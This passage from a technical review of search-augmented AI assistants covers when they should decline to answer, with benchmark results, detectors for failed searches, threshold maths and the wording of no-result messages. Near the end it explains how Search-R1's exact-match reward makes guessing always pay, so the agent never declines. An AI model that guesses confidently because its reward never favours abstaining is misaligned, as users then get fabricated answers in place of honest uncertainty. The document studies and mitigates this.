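- **Middle (231).** Another asks for the official language of the country that will host the 2050 Olympics. The model can identify the Olympics from a clue, but nobody knows the host.
- **End (442).** A third asks only which country will host those Games.

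The researchers ran ten recent models with their reasoning modes off and gave them no instruction to abstain. With search, each model could make up to eight calls. A response was correct only if it declined, asked for clarification or corrected the question for the right reason. "Overturned" is the share of a model's correct abstentions without search that became incorrect with search, and "rescued" is the share of its other responses that became correct with search.

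| Model | Correct, no search | Correct, search | Overturned | Rescued | Answered anyway, search | Ran out of searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4% | 42.9% | 20.4% | 16.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 32.5% | 29.5% | 28.0% | 9.0% | 59.8% | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% | 26.8% | 42.9% | 6.9% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 25.2% | 36.4% | 9.9% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
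| Kimi-K2.6 | 36.8% | 24.0% | 46.5% | 6.8% | 39.9% | 33.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 35.5% | 18.7% | 55.1% | 4.2% | 39.4% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.6% | 17.0% | 56.6% | 4.8% | 35.1% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4% | 16.2% | 67.3% | 7.5% | 26.1% | 54.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.1% | 15.6% | 57.3% | 6.1% | 32.5% | 51.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.5% | 13.8% | 64.2% | 6.7% | 35.5% | 50.4% |

The best score was 42.9%, and search lowered the score of every other model. The overturned rate is the share of correct abstentions that a model lost when it used search, and the rescued rate is the share of failures that it recovered. Without search, Claude Sonnet 5 abstained correctly on 352 questions and failed to on the other 537. With search, it lost 151 of the 352 and recovered 37 of the 537, which left 238 correct abstentions.

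Part of the loss in correct abstentions comes from the test's cut-off. If a model used all eight searches without replying, the researchers recorded a failure and didn't ask for a final response. Six models ended more than a third of their runs this way. A product would normally ask for a reply at that point, and some of those replies would be proper abstentions. The cut-off doesn't explain the whole loss, because GPT-5.4 ran out of searches only once and still lost 36.4% of its correct abstentions.

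Search can lead an assistant to answer a question it would otherwise have declined, because the results seem to fix a problem with the question. When asked about the most valuable team in Bo Jackson's league, Kimi-K2.5 without search pointed out that Jackson no longer plays. After seven searches, it treated his role as an ambassador for the Chicago White Sox as current team membership and named the most valuable team in the White Sox's league.

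Every model did best when the flaw was at the end of the question. GPT-5.4 was correct on 38.5% of those questions, compared with 16.7% when the flaw was at the start and 7.8% when it was in the middle. When another step follows a gap, models seem to continue to that step and miss a gap they would notice if the question ended there. Models handled false premises best, at 17% to 59%, and underspecified questions worst, at 1% to 12%. Retrieved pages can contradict a false premise but can't supply a detail that only the user knows, such as which country they mean by "we".

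### Where the fault lies

When models with search declined to answer, they gave the right reason in 84.7% to 98.4% of cases. GLM-5.1, the lowest-scoring model, was at the top of that range, with 123 of 125. This isn't surprising, because the prompt didn't encourage abstention, so a model was unlikely to decline unless it had detected the problem. Xie, Sun and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is committing to a non-answer, not working out the reason for one.

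Their other figures suggest that many models never notice the flaw. In about 527 of GPT-5.4's 888 completed runs, neither the passages nor the model's own text identified the problem. It declined correctly in 224 of the remaining 361. Most of its failures therefore came before it could have committed to anything. The high share of right reasons covers only the runs in which a model declined, so it can't show what the model had noticed in the others.

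Even when a retrieved passage had exposed the flaw in a question, models searched further and then answered anyway in 16% to 42% of cases. One question asked about the first number-one pop hit by the scientist who wrote the *Principia*. GPT-5.4's first search gave it enough to see that Isaac Newton had no pop hits, but it continued for another 15,000 tokens and answered with a song by Olivia Newton-John. Zhang and colleagues found similar behaviour in agents that judged the evidence correctly but didn't act on it. An agent therefore needs both a check for flaws in the question and a rule for what to do when it finds one.

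### No answer anywhere, or none in this index

OverSearchQA and HopRefusalBench use questions that no source could answer as written. In most failed searches by a company's assistant, the answer probably does exist, but the assistant's index doesn't hold it or the query didn't find it.

| Situation | What another search can do | Reply if nothing turns up |
|---|---|---|
| The query missed a document in the index | Find it | This search didn't find it |
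| The index lacks the document | Nothing, unless the agent tries another source | These records don't contain it |
| No source has the answer | At best, confirm that nobody knows | Nobody knows, or the question needs correcting |

The agent can often recognise the last situation from the question alone, and should then decline without searching. It has to search to tell the first two apart, so one or two wasted queries are reasonable.

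The abstention rates don't carry over between kinds of question. Any definite answer about the 2050 Olympic host is a guess, but an answer missing from one index may still be in the model's memory. When Chandradevan and colleagues removed the answers from an index, Claude Opus 5.5 with the ordinary search tool still answered about 41% of questions correctly from memory, and Qwen3-8B about 4%.

The results also show no clear sign that agents that search more abstain less. Qwen3-32B searched about once per question and declined to answer 21% and 41% of the time on the two datasets. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched four to six times per question and declined 16% and 41% of the time. Comparing two different models can't rule out an effect within a single model, like the one seen in o4-mini.

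An assistant searching a private index also gets little help from passages saying that the answer is unknown. An encyclopedia may say that nobody has found Atlantis, but a company's files rarely include a note that a contract is missing. The search tool or the surrounding software would have to supply that message.

The findings about stopping carry over better. Zhang and colleagues used questions that had real answers the failing tool couldn't return, and an agent faces the same situation when its index has a coverage gap. Their tests used mostly small models and small collections, so the limit of five useless results is only a starting point. A builder can set a better limit by checking the system's own logs for how often a third, fourth or fifth search has found the answer.

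## Detecting a failed search before answering

Models often answer even when the retrieved passages are insufficient, so a builder can add a separate check between the search and the reply. This check, called a detector here, scores or classifies the search results. If they look bad, the assistant can search again, try another source or decline to answer. The table lists the main types of detector, roughly from least to most compute.

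| Detector | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score statistics | Ranking scores, sometimes the question's length | Chance that the search succeeded | Overlooks on-topic passages that lack the answer |
| Reranker | The question and one passage at a time | Relevance score for each passage | Rewards the right subject even if the fact is missing |
| Retrieval evaluator | The question and one passage at a time | One of three actions | Misses evidence spread over several passages |
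| Sufficiency scorer | The question and all the passages | One score for the whole set | Misled by questions that reuse the passages' words |
| Language model as judge | The question and the passages | A verdict or rating | Slow, and often too generous or too strict |
| Selective answering | A judge's verdict and the model's confidence | Chance that the answer is wrong | Lets through answers from memory |

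Researchers often measure a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen successful search higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

### Statistics of the ranking scores

Query performance prediction means estimating whether a search succeeded without knowing which documents are relevant. The methods that need the least computation use only the ranking scores, which the search tool has already calculated.

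The simplest rule accepts a search if its top score is above a threshold. Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *The Magnitude Mirage*, compared this rule with measures of how much the scores vary, such as the gap between the first result and the k-th:

gap = s₁ − sₖ

The top-score rule gives the same result for any two searches with a top score of 0.85, even if their lower-ranked results score very differently. If the 25th result scores 0.55, the gap is 0.30 and the top passage stands out. If the 25th scores 0.80, the gap is only 0.05, which suggests that many passages are all vaguely similar to the question.

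Across 11 search methods, using the top score to tell failed searches from successful ones gave an AUROC of 0.583 to 0.754 on ordinary searches, where matching the meaning is enough. On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose questions require reasoning, the AUROC fell to 0.520 to 0.611, close to guessing. Measures of variation raised it to 0.590 to 0.653 for embedding search. That is still weak, and the test was lenient because a search counted as successful if it returned at least one relevant document.

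Holdcroft and colleagues also had a language model answer 1,384 BRIGHT questions, and it got 63.5% right. When they kept only the half with the largest gaps, accuracy rose to 68.8%, compared with 64.5% for the half with the highest top scores. An assistant that used the gap this way would decline half the questions and still get almost a third of the rest wrong.

A small gap between the top scores can also occur when the search has succeeded. In Microsoft's sample output, described earlier, the correct page came first, but the next two pages had nearly the same score.

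Combining many statistics works better. In *Your Retriever Already Knows*, Veselý, Průšek and Franc (2026) trained a small classifier on 24 features. They built it for a Czech nuclear regulator that can't send its data to outside AI services. Most of the features describe the shape of the score list, such as how quickly the scores fall. Five describe the question's form, such as its length and whether it contains numbers.

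On a benchmark of 14,514 questions about document pages in eight fields, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.856 and took 2 milliseconds per question. Using the top retrieval score alone gave an AUROC of 0.593. A local language model that read the retrieved pages reached 0.649 and took 6.3 seconds per question. It rated failed searches too highly, at an average of 0.77 out of 1.

The classifier had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on labelled questions from the same field, while the language model had only three examples in its prompt. The classifier's AUROC fell to 0.706 on fields left out of its training.

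On the regulator's own documents, the classifier detected questions on missing topics with an AUROC of 0.934. Among questions that the documents did answer, it was much worse at telling whether the right page was in the top five (0.764). The scores in the list are all similar when a whole topic is missing, but they may not be when only a fact is missing. GPT-4o wrote all these questions, so the features describing the question's form may also have picked up giveaways like those in the clue audit described earlier.

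Questions that need several passages are harder still, because a search can find one and miss another. Bacellar (2026), in *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval*, used up to nine features from two rounds of search to estimate the probability that the top five passages included every one needed. In a system where a language model also helped choose the passages, at least one needed passage was missing for 39.5% of the MuSiQue test questions, compared with 20.6% of the half with the highest predicted probability.

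The most useful feature on MuSiQue was the question's length, since longer questions tended to need more steps. On HoVer, a fact-checking dataset, it was the average of the top three scores.

The figures only partly support Bacellar's claim that failures are harder to predict when a system uses embedding search alone. Averaged over all thresholds, the MuSiQue predictor raised the share of answered questions with complete evidence, compared with random abstention, by 0.19 when the system used embedding search alone and by 0.21 when the language model helped. The main difference was that embedding search alone missed a needed passage more often, for 62.1% of the questions.

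Retrieval scores sometimes can't separate relevant passages from irrelevant ones. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, for which only about 20% of the retrieved passages were relevant. Every score threshold its developers tried either kept irrelevant passages or discarded relevant ones.

### Rerankers and Corrective RAG

Many rerankers are cross-encoders, which process the question and a passage together instead of converting each to a vector separately. A builder can treat a search as failed when the reranker scores every passage below a threshold.

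Chandradevan and colleagues compared a reranker with statistics of BM25 scores for detecting unanswerable questions, using their index with the answers removed. They set both thresholds to allow false alarms on about 5% of answerable questions. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the reranker detected 26% of the unanswerable questions from Natural Questions, and the BM25 statistics detected 16%. On HotpotQA, the figures were 39% and 37%.

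A reranker's main weakness is that it scores passages by their subject. *TASR* (2026), a study of when to stop searching, tried treating a high reranker score as a sign of good enough evidence. This stopped the search after the first round on nearly every question, including many where the model's answer was still wrong.

The best detector also depends on the data. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) compared three detectors on two datasets. The third is a model trained to find an answer in a passage or report that there is none. The table gives the AUROC for telling answerable from unanswerable questions.

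| Detector | SQuAD | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Reranker trained on MS MARCO | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Answer-finding model trained on SQuAD | 0.86 | 0.70 |

Each of the two trained models did best on the dataset it was trained on and worst on the other. A builder therefore can't pick a detector from published results alone and has to test candidates on the system's own questions.

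Using a reranker only to improve the ranking may make it harder for the answering model to detect gaps in the retrieved passages. In *DeclineCraft*, 12 models correctly declined an average of 54.7% of unanswerable questions, but 49.8% after a reranker and query rewriting were added. Few of the individual comparisons were statistically significant, but the drop is consistent with Amiraz and colleagues' finding that reranked passages are more distracting.

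In *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024) describe Corrective RAG, a method that uses passage scores to choose one of three actions. They trained a retrieval evaluator, a language model with 770 million parameters, to score each passage from −1 to 1. Two thresholds determine which action the system takes. The table uses the thresholds for PopQA, a set of factual questions, as given in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026).

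| Action | Condition | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | At least one passage scores above 0.59 | Splits the passages into short pieces, drops the irrelevant ones and rejoins the rest |
| Incorrect | Every passage scores below −0.99 | Discards the passages and searches the web |
| Ambiguous | Any other case | Combines the refined passages with web results |

The lower threshold is almost at the bottom of the scale, so the system discards its passages only when the evaluator rates all of them as almost certainly useless. A single passage scoring above the upper threshold is enough to trigger "Correct". For the question about when the director of *Parasite* was born, the passage naming Bong could do this even though no passage gives his birth year.

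The three actions do not include declining to answer. This suits public facts, which a web search may find. But if a contract is missing from a company's files, a web search will only find other companies' contracts, so a builder would need to add declining as a fourth action.

### RINSE, a scorer for the whole set of passages

Chen, Hua and Xiao designed RINSE to evaluate all the passages together before the answering model runs. It uses three small models, called readers, that produce scores instead of text.

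1. The content reader checks whether the passages cover every part of the question. It cuts the question into overlapping groups of four tokens and finds the best match for each group, using shared rare words and a small reranker. If the passages only name Bong and mention the 2019 award, the group containing "born" has no good match.
2. The span reader looks for a phrase in any passage that could be the answer. It subtracts the score for "no answer" from the score of the best phrase, and keeps the highest result from any passage.
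3. The latent reader checks whether the passages are sufficient in combination. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters reads the question and the five best passages. RINSE then compares the model's hidden state with the average difference between sufficient and insufficient examples from other datasets.

Scores tend to rise with the number of passages, because more text offers more chances of a match. RINSE therefore subtracts the score it would expect for a set of that size, which it estimates from training examples. It then puts the three readers on a common scale and adds them with equal weight:

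RINSE score = Σ (raw score − expected score for n passages − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the size-corrected scores in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the content reader scores the *Parasite* passages at 1.4, the expected score is 2.0, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.6. The content reader then contributes (1.4 − 2.0 − 0) / 0.6 = −1.0. If the span reader contributes 0.5, because "2019" looks like a possible date, and the latent reader contributes −0.8, the total is −1.3. The system would treat the search as failed if its threshold were above −1.3.

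The researchers tested RINSE on the paired cases from their clue audit. They again measured pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the sufficient case scores higher. The table shows the results on six datasets. Self-RAG's critic, the best of ten earlier methods, is a 7-billion-parameter model that rates each passage's relevance. The researchers prompted GPT-6 Luna with the instructions that Joren and colleagues wrote for their automatic rater.

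| Method | Average | SQuAD 2.0 | Weakest dataset | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINSE | 0.837 | 0.684 | 0.684 (SQuAD 2.0) | 36.5 ms |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.784 | 0.799 | 0.676 (NeoQA) | Not reported |
| Self-RAG's critic | 0.746 | 0.752 | 0.644 (NeoQA) | 44.3 ms |
| Corrective RAG's evaluator | 0.632 | 0.626 | 0.549 (NeoQA) | 39.4 ms |

RINSE was weakest on SQuAD 2.0, where both GPT-6 Luna and Self-RAG's critic did better. The unanswerable questions in that dataset reuse the paragraph's words, so the content reader finds matches for them and scores only 0.579 by itself.

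RINSE's lead over GPT-6 Luna comes partly from the scoring. Luna gave only a yes or no, so its scores tied on 26% to 57% of the pairs, depending on the dataset. It might have done better with a graded rating. In a comparison of real results from keyword and embedding search, the gap nearly closed, with RINSE at 0.813 and Luna at 0.800.

Each reader handles a different kind of gap. In NeoQA, deleting the needed article leaves other plausible answers in the news stories. The span reader scored 0.508 there, while the content reader alone scored 0.799, higher than the full sum's 0.773. But removing any one reader lowered the average across all six datasets, so the sum is safer when a builder doesn't know which gaps to expect.

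Long lists of passages reduce accuracy and add delay. Adding 20 unrelated passages to both sides of each pair lowered average accuracy from 0.847 to 0.804, and accuracy on IIRC from 0.925 to 0.790. The slowest 5% of cases took at least 603 milliseconds, mostly because of the reranker.

Pairwise accuracy overstates how useful RINSE is for deciding whether a system should answer. The test compares two sets of passages built from the same example, but a working system has only one set and needs a single threshold for all questions. When the researchers put RINSE in front of the 12 open models from their earlier test, the share of insufficient cases that the models answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, and the share of sufficient cases they answered fell from 86.1% to 78.3%. RINSE therefore prevented some unsupported answers, but the models still gave most of them.

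### Language models as judges

A larger language model can read the passages and decide whether they are sufficient. Joren and colleagues built their automatic rater this way, giving Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition of sufficient evidence, one worked example, the question and the passages.

The rater agreed with the human labels in 107 (93%) of the 115 difficult cases mentioned earlier, in which the passages often named the right people or places but lacked the needed fact. With so few cases, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. Without the worked example, accuracy fell to 87%.

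FLAMe, a smaller rating model with 24 billion parameters, reached 87.8%. It can't read long inputs, so the researchers split the passages into chunks and counted the evidence as sufficient if any one chunk was. This could miss an answer split across chunks. Checking whether the passages contained the correct answer's words was right in 80.9% of cases, but that requires an answer key.

Other judges have been much less reliable. The one Veselý and colleagues tested was too lenient with failed searches. Chandradevan and colleagues used an overly strict judge, based on Qwen3-8B, that discarded every passage that couldn't support an answer or an intermediate step. It caught 61% of the unanswerable questions from Natural Questions and 71% of those from HotpotQA, more than any other detector they tried, but it also wrongly flagged 28% and 34% of the answerable ones, respectively.

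A weak judge can still add information. On the Czech regulator's documents, Veselý and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.893 from the score statistics and 0.832 from the judge. Adding the judge's rating to the statistics as a feature raised the AUROC to 0.911, but every question then took over six seconds. On the larger benchmark, the improvement was not statistically significant.

### Combining the verdict with the model's confidence

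An assistant that declined whenever the passages fell short would withhold many correct answers, even with a perfect rater judging the passages, because models can often answer from memory. Joren and colleagues instead propose selective answering, which also uses the model's confidence.

The system first collects two signals:

- **Sufficiency.** FLAMe labels the passages as sufficient or insufficient.
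- **Confidence.** Gemini and GPT models give their two most likely answers with a probability for each, and the system keeps the higher one. For open models, the researchers sampled 20 answers and asked the model five times whether the answer was correct.

A logistic regression, a simple formula fitted to past examples, then combines the signals into a probability that the answer is wrong. The assistant withholds the answer if this probability is too high. High confidence or sufficient passages might be enough for an answer to pass, even without the other.

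The researchers measured two quantities:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

selective accuracy = correct answers / questions answered

Answering a smaller share of questions, or lowering coverage, should raise selective accuracy, the share of given answers that are correct, because the system drops its least reliable answers first. Adding the sufficiency label raised selective accuracy by 2% to 10% over using confidence alone. On HotpotQA, the gain for Gemini 1.5 Pro was over 5% at about 70% coverage. If that means five percentage points, the user gets three or four fewer wrong answers per 100 questions asked.

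The sufficiency label didn't always help. Gemma 2 27B answered only 18.4% of the MuSiQue questions correctly, and the label had zero weight in the fitted formula. When a model gets most questions wrong whatever the passages contain, knowing that the passages are sufficient doesn't help much in predicting whether its answer is right.

Selective answering takes the most compute of these methods, because the model has to produce an answer before the system can decide whether to show it. It also lets the system show answers that come from the model's memory, if the model is confident in them. A builder who wants only grounded answers would have to reject every answer produced from insufficient passages, however confident the model is.

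### Choosing a threshold

Every detector that gives a score needs a threshold, and the right one depends on how often the search fails. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 questions and its index lacks the answer to 100 of them. A detector has 37% recall, meaning that it catches 37% of the gaps, and raises false alarms on 5% of the covered questions:

gaps caught = 100 × 0.37 = 37

covered questions wrongly stopped = 900 × 0.05 = 45

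The detector misses 63 questions that the index doesn't cover. More than half of its 82 alarms are false, because the index covers nine times as many questions as it leaves uncovered.

In the next table, the detector stays the same and the share of uncovered questions varies. The last column uses the earlier scoring rule with a four-point penalty for wrong answers. This column assumes that without the detector the assistant would answer every covered question correctly and every uncovered one wrongly.

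| Uncovered questions | Gaps caught | Covered questions stopped | Alarms that are right | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7 | 49 | 13% | −19 |
| 10% | 37 | 45 | 45% | +103 |
| 20% | 74 | 40 | 65% | +256 |
| 50% | 185 | 25 | 88% | +715 |

The detector becomes worth using when the index lacks the answer to about 3% of questions. If the penalty for a wrong answer were only one point, that threshold would be about 12%. Before choosing a detector, a builder should therefore estimate how often the index lacks the answer, by hand-checking a sample of real questions, and how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

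Chandradevan and colleagues got the 37% recall using BM25 score statistics on HotpotQA. They set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, but the rate on the test questions was 7.0%. The table applies their measured rates for four detectors to 1,000 questions, 100 of them uncovered, with the same scoring rule.

| Detector | Recall | False alarms | Gaps caught | Covered questions stopped | Change in score |
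|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 score statistics | 37.0% | 7.0% | 37 | 63 | +85 |
| Reranker, strict limit on false alarms | 39.3% | 6.0% | 39 | 54 | +103 |
| Reranker, looser limit | 61.0% | 11.3% | 61 | 102 | +142 |
| Language model as judge | 71.0% | 34.3% | 71 | 309 | −25 |

The judge catches the most gaps but does the most harm, because it blocks answers to a third of the questions that the index covers. If the index didn't cover half the questions, the judge would perform better than the other three detectors. The best detector for an index with few gaps may therefore be a poor choice for one with many.

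An assistant can respond to an alarm by checking it or by searching again. It could run a detector that needs little compute on every question and send only the alarms, 82 in the first example, to the judge. If the detector and the judge made independent mistakes, the judge would also flag about 26 of the 37 real gaps and 15 of the 45 false alarms. In practice they probably share some mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller. A better search may not help with many questions. In Bacellar's tests, a more thorough second pass recovered 27 of 203 failures.

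False alarms add up when an agent searches several times. If each search has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in four searches is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. Chandradevan and colleagues set their thresholds using queries from Qwen3-8B, which usually searched about once per question. On Natural Questions, the BM25 detector raised a false alarm for 5.4% of answerable questions with that model but 13.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5, which searches more. A builder who changes the agent should therefore set the threshold again.

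A threshold that works on past questions may also fail on new ones. Bacellar repeatedly split 1,000 MuSiQue questions in half, used one half to choose a threshold that kept the share of answers with incomplete evidence below a target, and tested it on the other half. The threshold missed the target in 56% to 67% of the splits, depending on the target.

A more cautious method accepts a threshold only if a statistical upper limit on the failure rate meets the target. It missed the target in 4% to 7% of the splits, but the system answered fewer questions. With a target of 30% incomplete evidence, the system answered 64% of questions instead of 80%. With a target of 20%, the method found no acceptable threshold in 60% of the splits, so the system declined every question in those splits. About 500 labelled questions were too few to guarantee a failure rate that low, so a builder who needs a strict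 limit has to label more questions or improve the search.

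## Getting the model to act on a failed search

A detector is useful only if the model behaves differently when the detector flags a failed search. Builders can change what they tell the model, which also works for closed models, or train it to decline to answer when evidence is missing.

Chandradevan and colleagues tested the first approach with a search tool that could return a short no-result message instead of passages. They first sent the message only when they knew the answer was missing, to separate the agent's reaction from the detector's mistakes.

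### An index with the answer removed

The researchers ran each question twice on an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. In the answerable run, the index was intact. In the unanswerable run, a filter removed every passage from the articles that supported the answer, about 30 per question, and any other passage that contained the answer's words.

To keep only questions for which this left a real gap, they dropped yes-or-no questions, questions answered by a number or a year, and any question whose answer still appeared in the 50 best remaining passages. This left 257 of 2,837 questions from Natural Questions and 783 of 5,918 from HotpotQA, of which they used 300. They later scanned all 266,969 passages that agents had seen in unanswerable runs and found no correct answers, so an agent that answered correctly must have relied on memory.

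Agents could search up to eight times before giving a short final answer. The standard prompt already told them to reply "unknown" if they couldn't answer, but the tool's description didn't mention that a search might fail.

The table gives results for six of the seven agents, averaged over the two datasets. All figures come from unanswerable runs, and the last three columns cover runs where every search returned the message. The "instruction" column refers to an extra sentence in the system prompt saying that without supporting evidence the agent "must answer unknown rather than guess".

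| Agent | Declined, ordinary tool | Declined, instruction | Declined, message | Wrong, message | Right from memory, message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 26% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 40% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 47% | 45% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | Not tested | 1% | 94% | 5% |

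The message raised the two Qwen models' average abstention rate from 23% to 97% and cut their wrong answers from 72% to 3%. Haiku's average abstention rate rose from 28% to 57%. With the message, Haiku declined 80% of the HotpotQA questions but only 34% of those from Natural Questions. The abstention rate of the seventh agent, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, rose only from 9% to 21% on HotpotQA.

For the Qwen models and Haiku, the message worked far better than the instruction. Unlike the instruction, the message spares the model from having to judge whether the passages contain evidence, which is hard when they are on topic. *DeclineCraft* also suggests that models are poor judges of their own evidence. In 30 of 40 configurations, models admitted a knowledge gap significantly less often when they could assess their passages and request up to two more searches than after a single search. Their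 accuracy on answerable questions barely changed.

### Why Sonnet and Opus kept answering

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly ignored the message and answered from memory. On average, they were right on 39% of the unanswerable questions and wrong on about 43%. Sonnet gave no final answer in about a quarter of its runs. If a right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, the models score −4 per 100 questions, slightly worse than declining everything. With the earlier four-point penalty for wrong answers, they score −133.

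These models may use search partly to check what they already remember, in which case they still have an answer after a search fails. Chandradevan and colleagues noticed that Claude models often searched for an answer they already suspected. The filter for stray passages containing the answer acted on 27% to 36% of the Claude models' searches, compared with 18% to 24% for Qwen.

The system-prompt instruction increased abstention more than the message did for both models, raising their average rate from 1% to 17%. But for Opus, the extra abstentions mostly replaced correct answers. Compared with the ordinary tool, the instruction reduced Opus's correct answers from 41% to 26% of the unanswerable questions, and its wrong answers only from 51% to 47%. Sonnet gave three fewer correct answers and six fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

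A builder who allows only grounded answers would still count this as progress, because no passage supported any of those answers. Using the instruction with Opus would do little for someone who mainly wants fewer errors. The instruction didn't lower either model's accuracy in runs where the index held the answer.

The researchers combined the message and the instruction only for the Qwen models, which already declined nearly everything. Whether the combination would work on Sonnet and Opus is still unknown.

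### How to word the message

Chandradevan and colleagues compared five ways of reporting a failed search. The table shows how often agents declined unanswerable questions, averaged over the two datasets.

| What the tool returned | Qwen3-8B | Haiku 4.5 | Average with Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages | 13.8% | 28.2% | 24.4% |
| A warning, then the passages | 18.3% | 29.4% | 29.2% |
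| An empty list | 91.2% | 48.5% | 79.4% |
| The code NULL_RESULT | 89.7% | 49.7% | 79.5% |
| The code and an explanation | 94.0% | 57.3% | 83.7% |
| The code, the explanation and a suggestion | 96.8% | 80.7% | 92.5% |

The main comparison used the explanation, which began "No reliable results were found for this query" and added that the index might lack the information. The suggestion was for the agent to "consider a different query, or answer 'unknown'".

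The paper describes its averages for the different wordings as covering two agents, Qwen3-8B and Haiku, but they match its full results table only if a third, Qwen3-32B, is included. Without Qwen3-32B, the explanation would average 75.6% instead of 83.7%, and the suggestion 88.7% instead of 92.5%. The order of the wordings barely changes, but the suggestion's advantage over the explanation grows from about 9 to 13 percentage points, because Qwen3-32B declined nearly every question whichever message replaced the passages.

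Most of the effect comes from withholding the passages. An empty list with no explanation raised the three-agent average from 24% to 79%. The explanatory text matters more for Haiku, which declined 49% of questions after an empty list and 81% after the full message. On HotpotQA, adding a suggestion to answer "unknown" also reduced Qwen3-8B's searches per question from 4.1, with the explanation alone, to 1.7.

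The warning called the passages "low-confidence results" that might be irrelevant, but it failed because the agent could still see them, including names and dates that could pass for an answer. Chandradevan and colleagues conclude that the agent anchors on whatever text is visible. Dip and colleagues found the same pattern with faulty counts, where a warning helped much less than withholding the number. Numerical search scores didn't help either, since Qwen3-8B declined to answer about as often with the ordinary results alone as in a condition that apparently added the scores.

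Announcing the message in advance is unnecessary, at least for Qwen3-8B. It abstained about 94% of the time whether or not the tool's description said that a search might return no result.

Like the "retrieval_status" line that Sethi and colleagues had models write after a tool failure, these messages give the model an explicit alternative to answering. But a search tool usually can't detect its own failures, so a real system needs a separate detector to trigger the message.

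### What a better detector is worth

The agents' accuracy on answerable questions didn't change in the main comparison because the message never appeared for those questions. But a real detector will miss some gaps and wrongly block some good searches. To show the effect of these mistakes, Chandradevan and colleagues plotted Qwen3-8B's abstention rate against the detector's recall, the share of unanswerable questions for which the tool sent at least one message. They drew the curve using perfect detectors and artificial ones that missed a known share of gaps.

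A simple formula gives the approximate shape:

abstention rate ≈ r · A + (1 − r) · B

Here r is the recall, A is the abstention rate when the tool always sends the message, and B is the rate when it never does. On Natural Questions, A is 90.7% and B is 15.2%, so ten extra points of recall should produce about 7.5 more abstentions per 100 unanswerable questions. A builder can use this to estimate a detector's effect before installing it.

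The researchers then tested four real detectors. The previous section explains how they work and gives their false-alarm rates. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, with Natural Questions first and HotpotQA second in each cell.

| Detector | Recall | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 0% | 15.2%, 12.3% | 31.5%, 28.0% |
| BM25 score statistics | 16.0%, 37.0% | 25.7%, 25.7% | 31.1%, 28.3% |
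| Reranker, strict limit on false alarms | 25.7%, 39.3% | 29.2%, 32.0% | 31.5%, 30.0% |
| Reranker, looser limit | 46.3%, 61.0% | 45.1%, 45.0% | 30.7%, 29.7% |
| Language model as judge | 61.1%, 71.0% | 53.7%, 57.0% | 30.4%, 27.0% |
| Perfect detector | 100%, 100% | 90.7%, 97.3% | 31.5%, 28.0% |

All four detectors fell on or near the measured curve. They also came fairly close to the formula on Natural Questions, where the looser reranker had a predicted rate of 50% and a measured rate of 45%. On HotpotQA, the predicted rate was 64%, but the measured rate was again 45%. The HotpotQA prediction is probably too high because recall counts a question as caught after a single message, even though the agent's other searches may still return misleading passages.

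That problem is worse for Haiku, which searched about six times per HotpotQA question. The looser reranker sent at least one message on 85% of the unanswerable questions, yet Haiku's abstention rate rose only from 40.7% to 45.0%. With a perfect detector, the rate was 80.3%. Chandradevan and colleagues conclude that the detector is the bottleneck for agents that act on the message. That conclusion fits Qwen3-8B well, but an agent that searches repeatedly needs either a detector that catches nearly every failed search or software that stops the agent after several messages.

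The judge wrongly blocked at least one search on about 30% of the answerable questions, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by only one percentage point. Qwen3-8B got less than a third of these questions right anyway, so many of the wrongly blocked searches were probably for questions it would have failed. The judge also removes irrelevant passages, which may have helped with other questions. Better readers answer more questions correctly, so wrongly blocking their searches can do more harm. On HotpotQA, the judge cut accuracy from 32% to 24% for Qwen3-32B and from 54% to 45% for Haiku.

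### Why Search-R1 never declines

Search-R1 is an open search agent that Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at each task, a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The only score was an exact match with the correct answer:

reward = 1 if the answer matches, otherwise 0

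"Unknown" scores no higher than a wrong answer, as in benchmarks that score only accuracy, so guessing is always the best policy. The training prompt also gave the model no option to decline, only instructions to reason, search any number of times, and provide an answer.

One of the two training algorithms that Jin and colleagues used shows how this discourages abstention. It compares several attempts at the same question:

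advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

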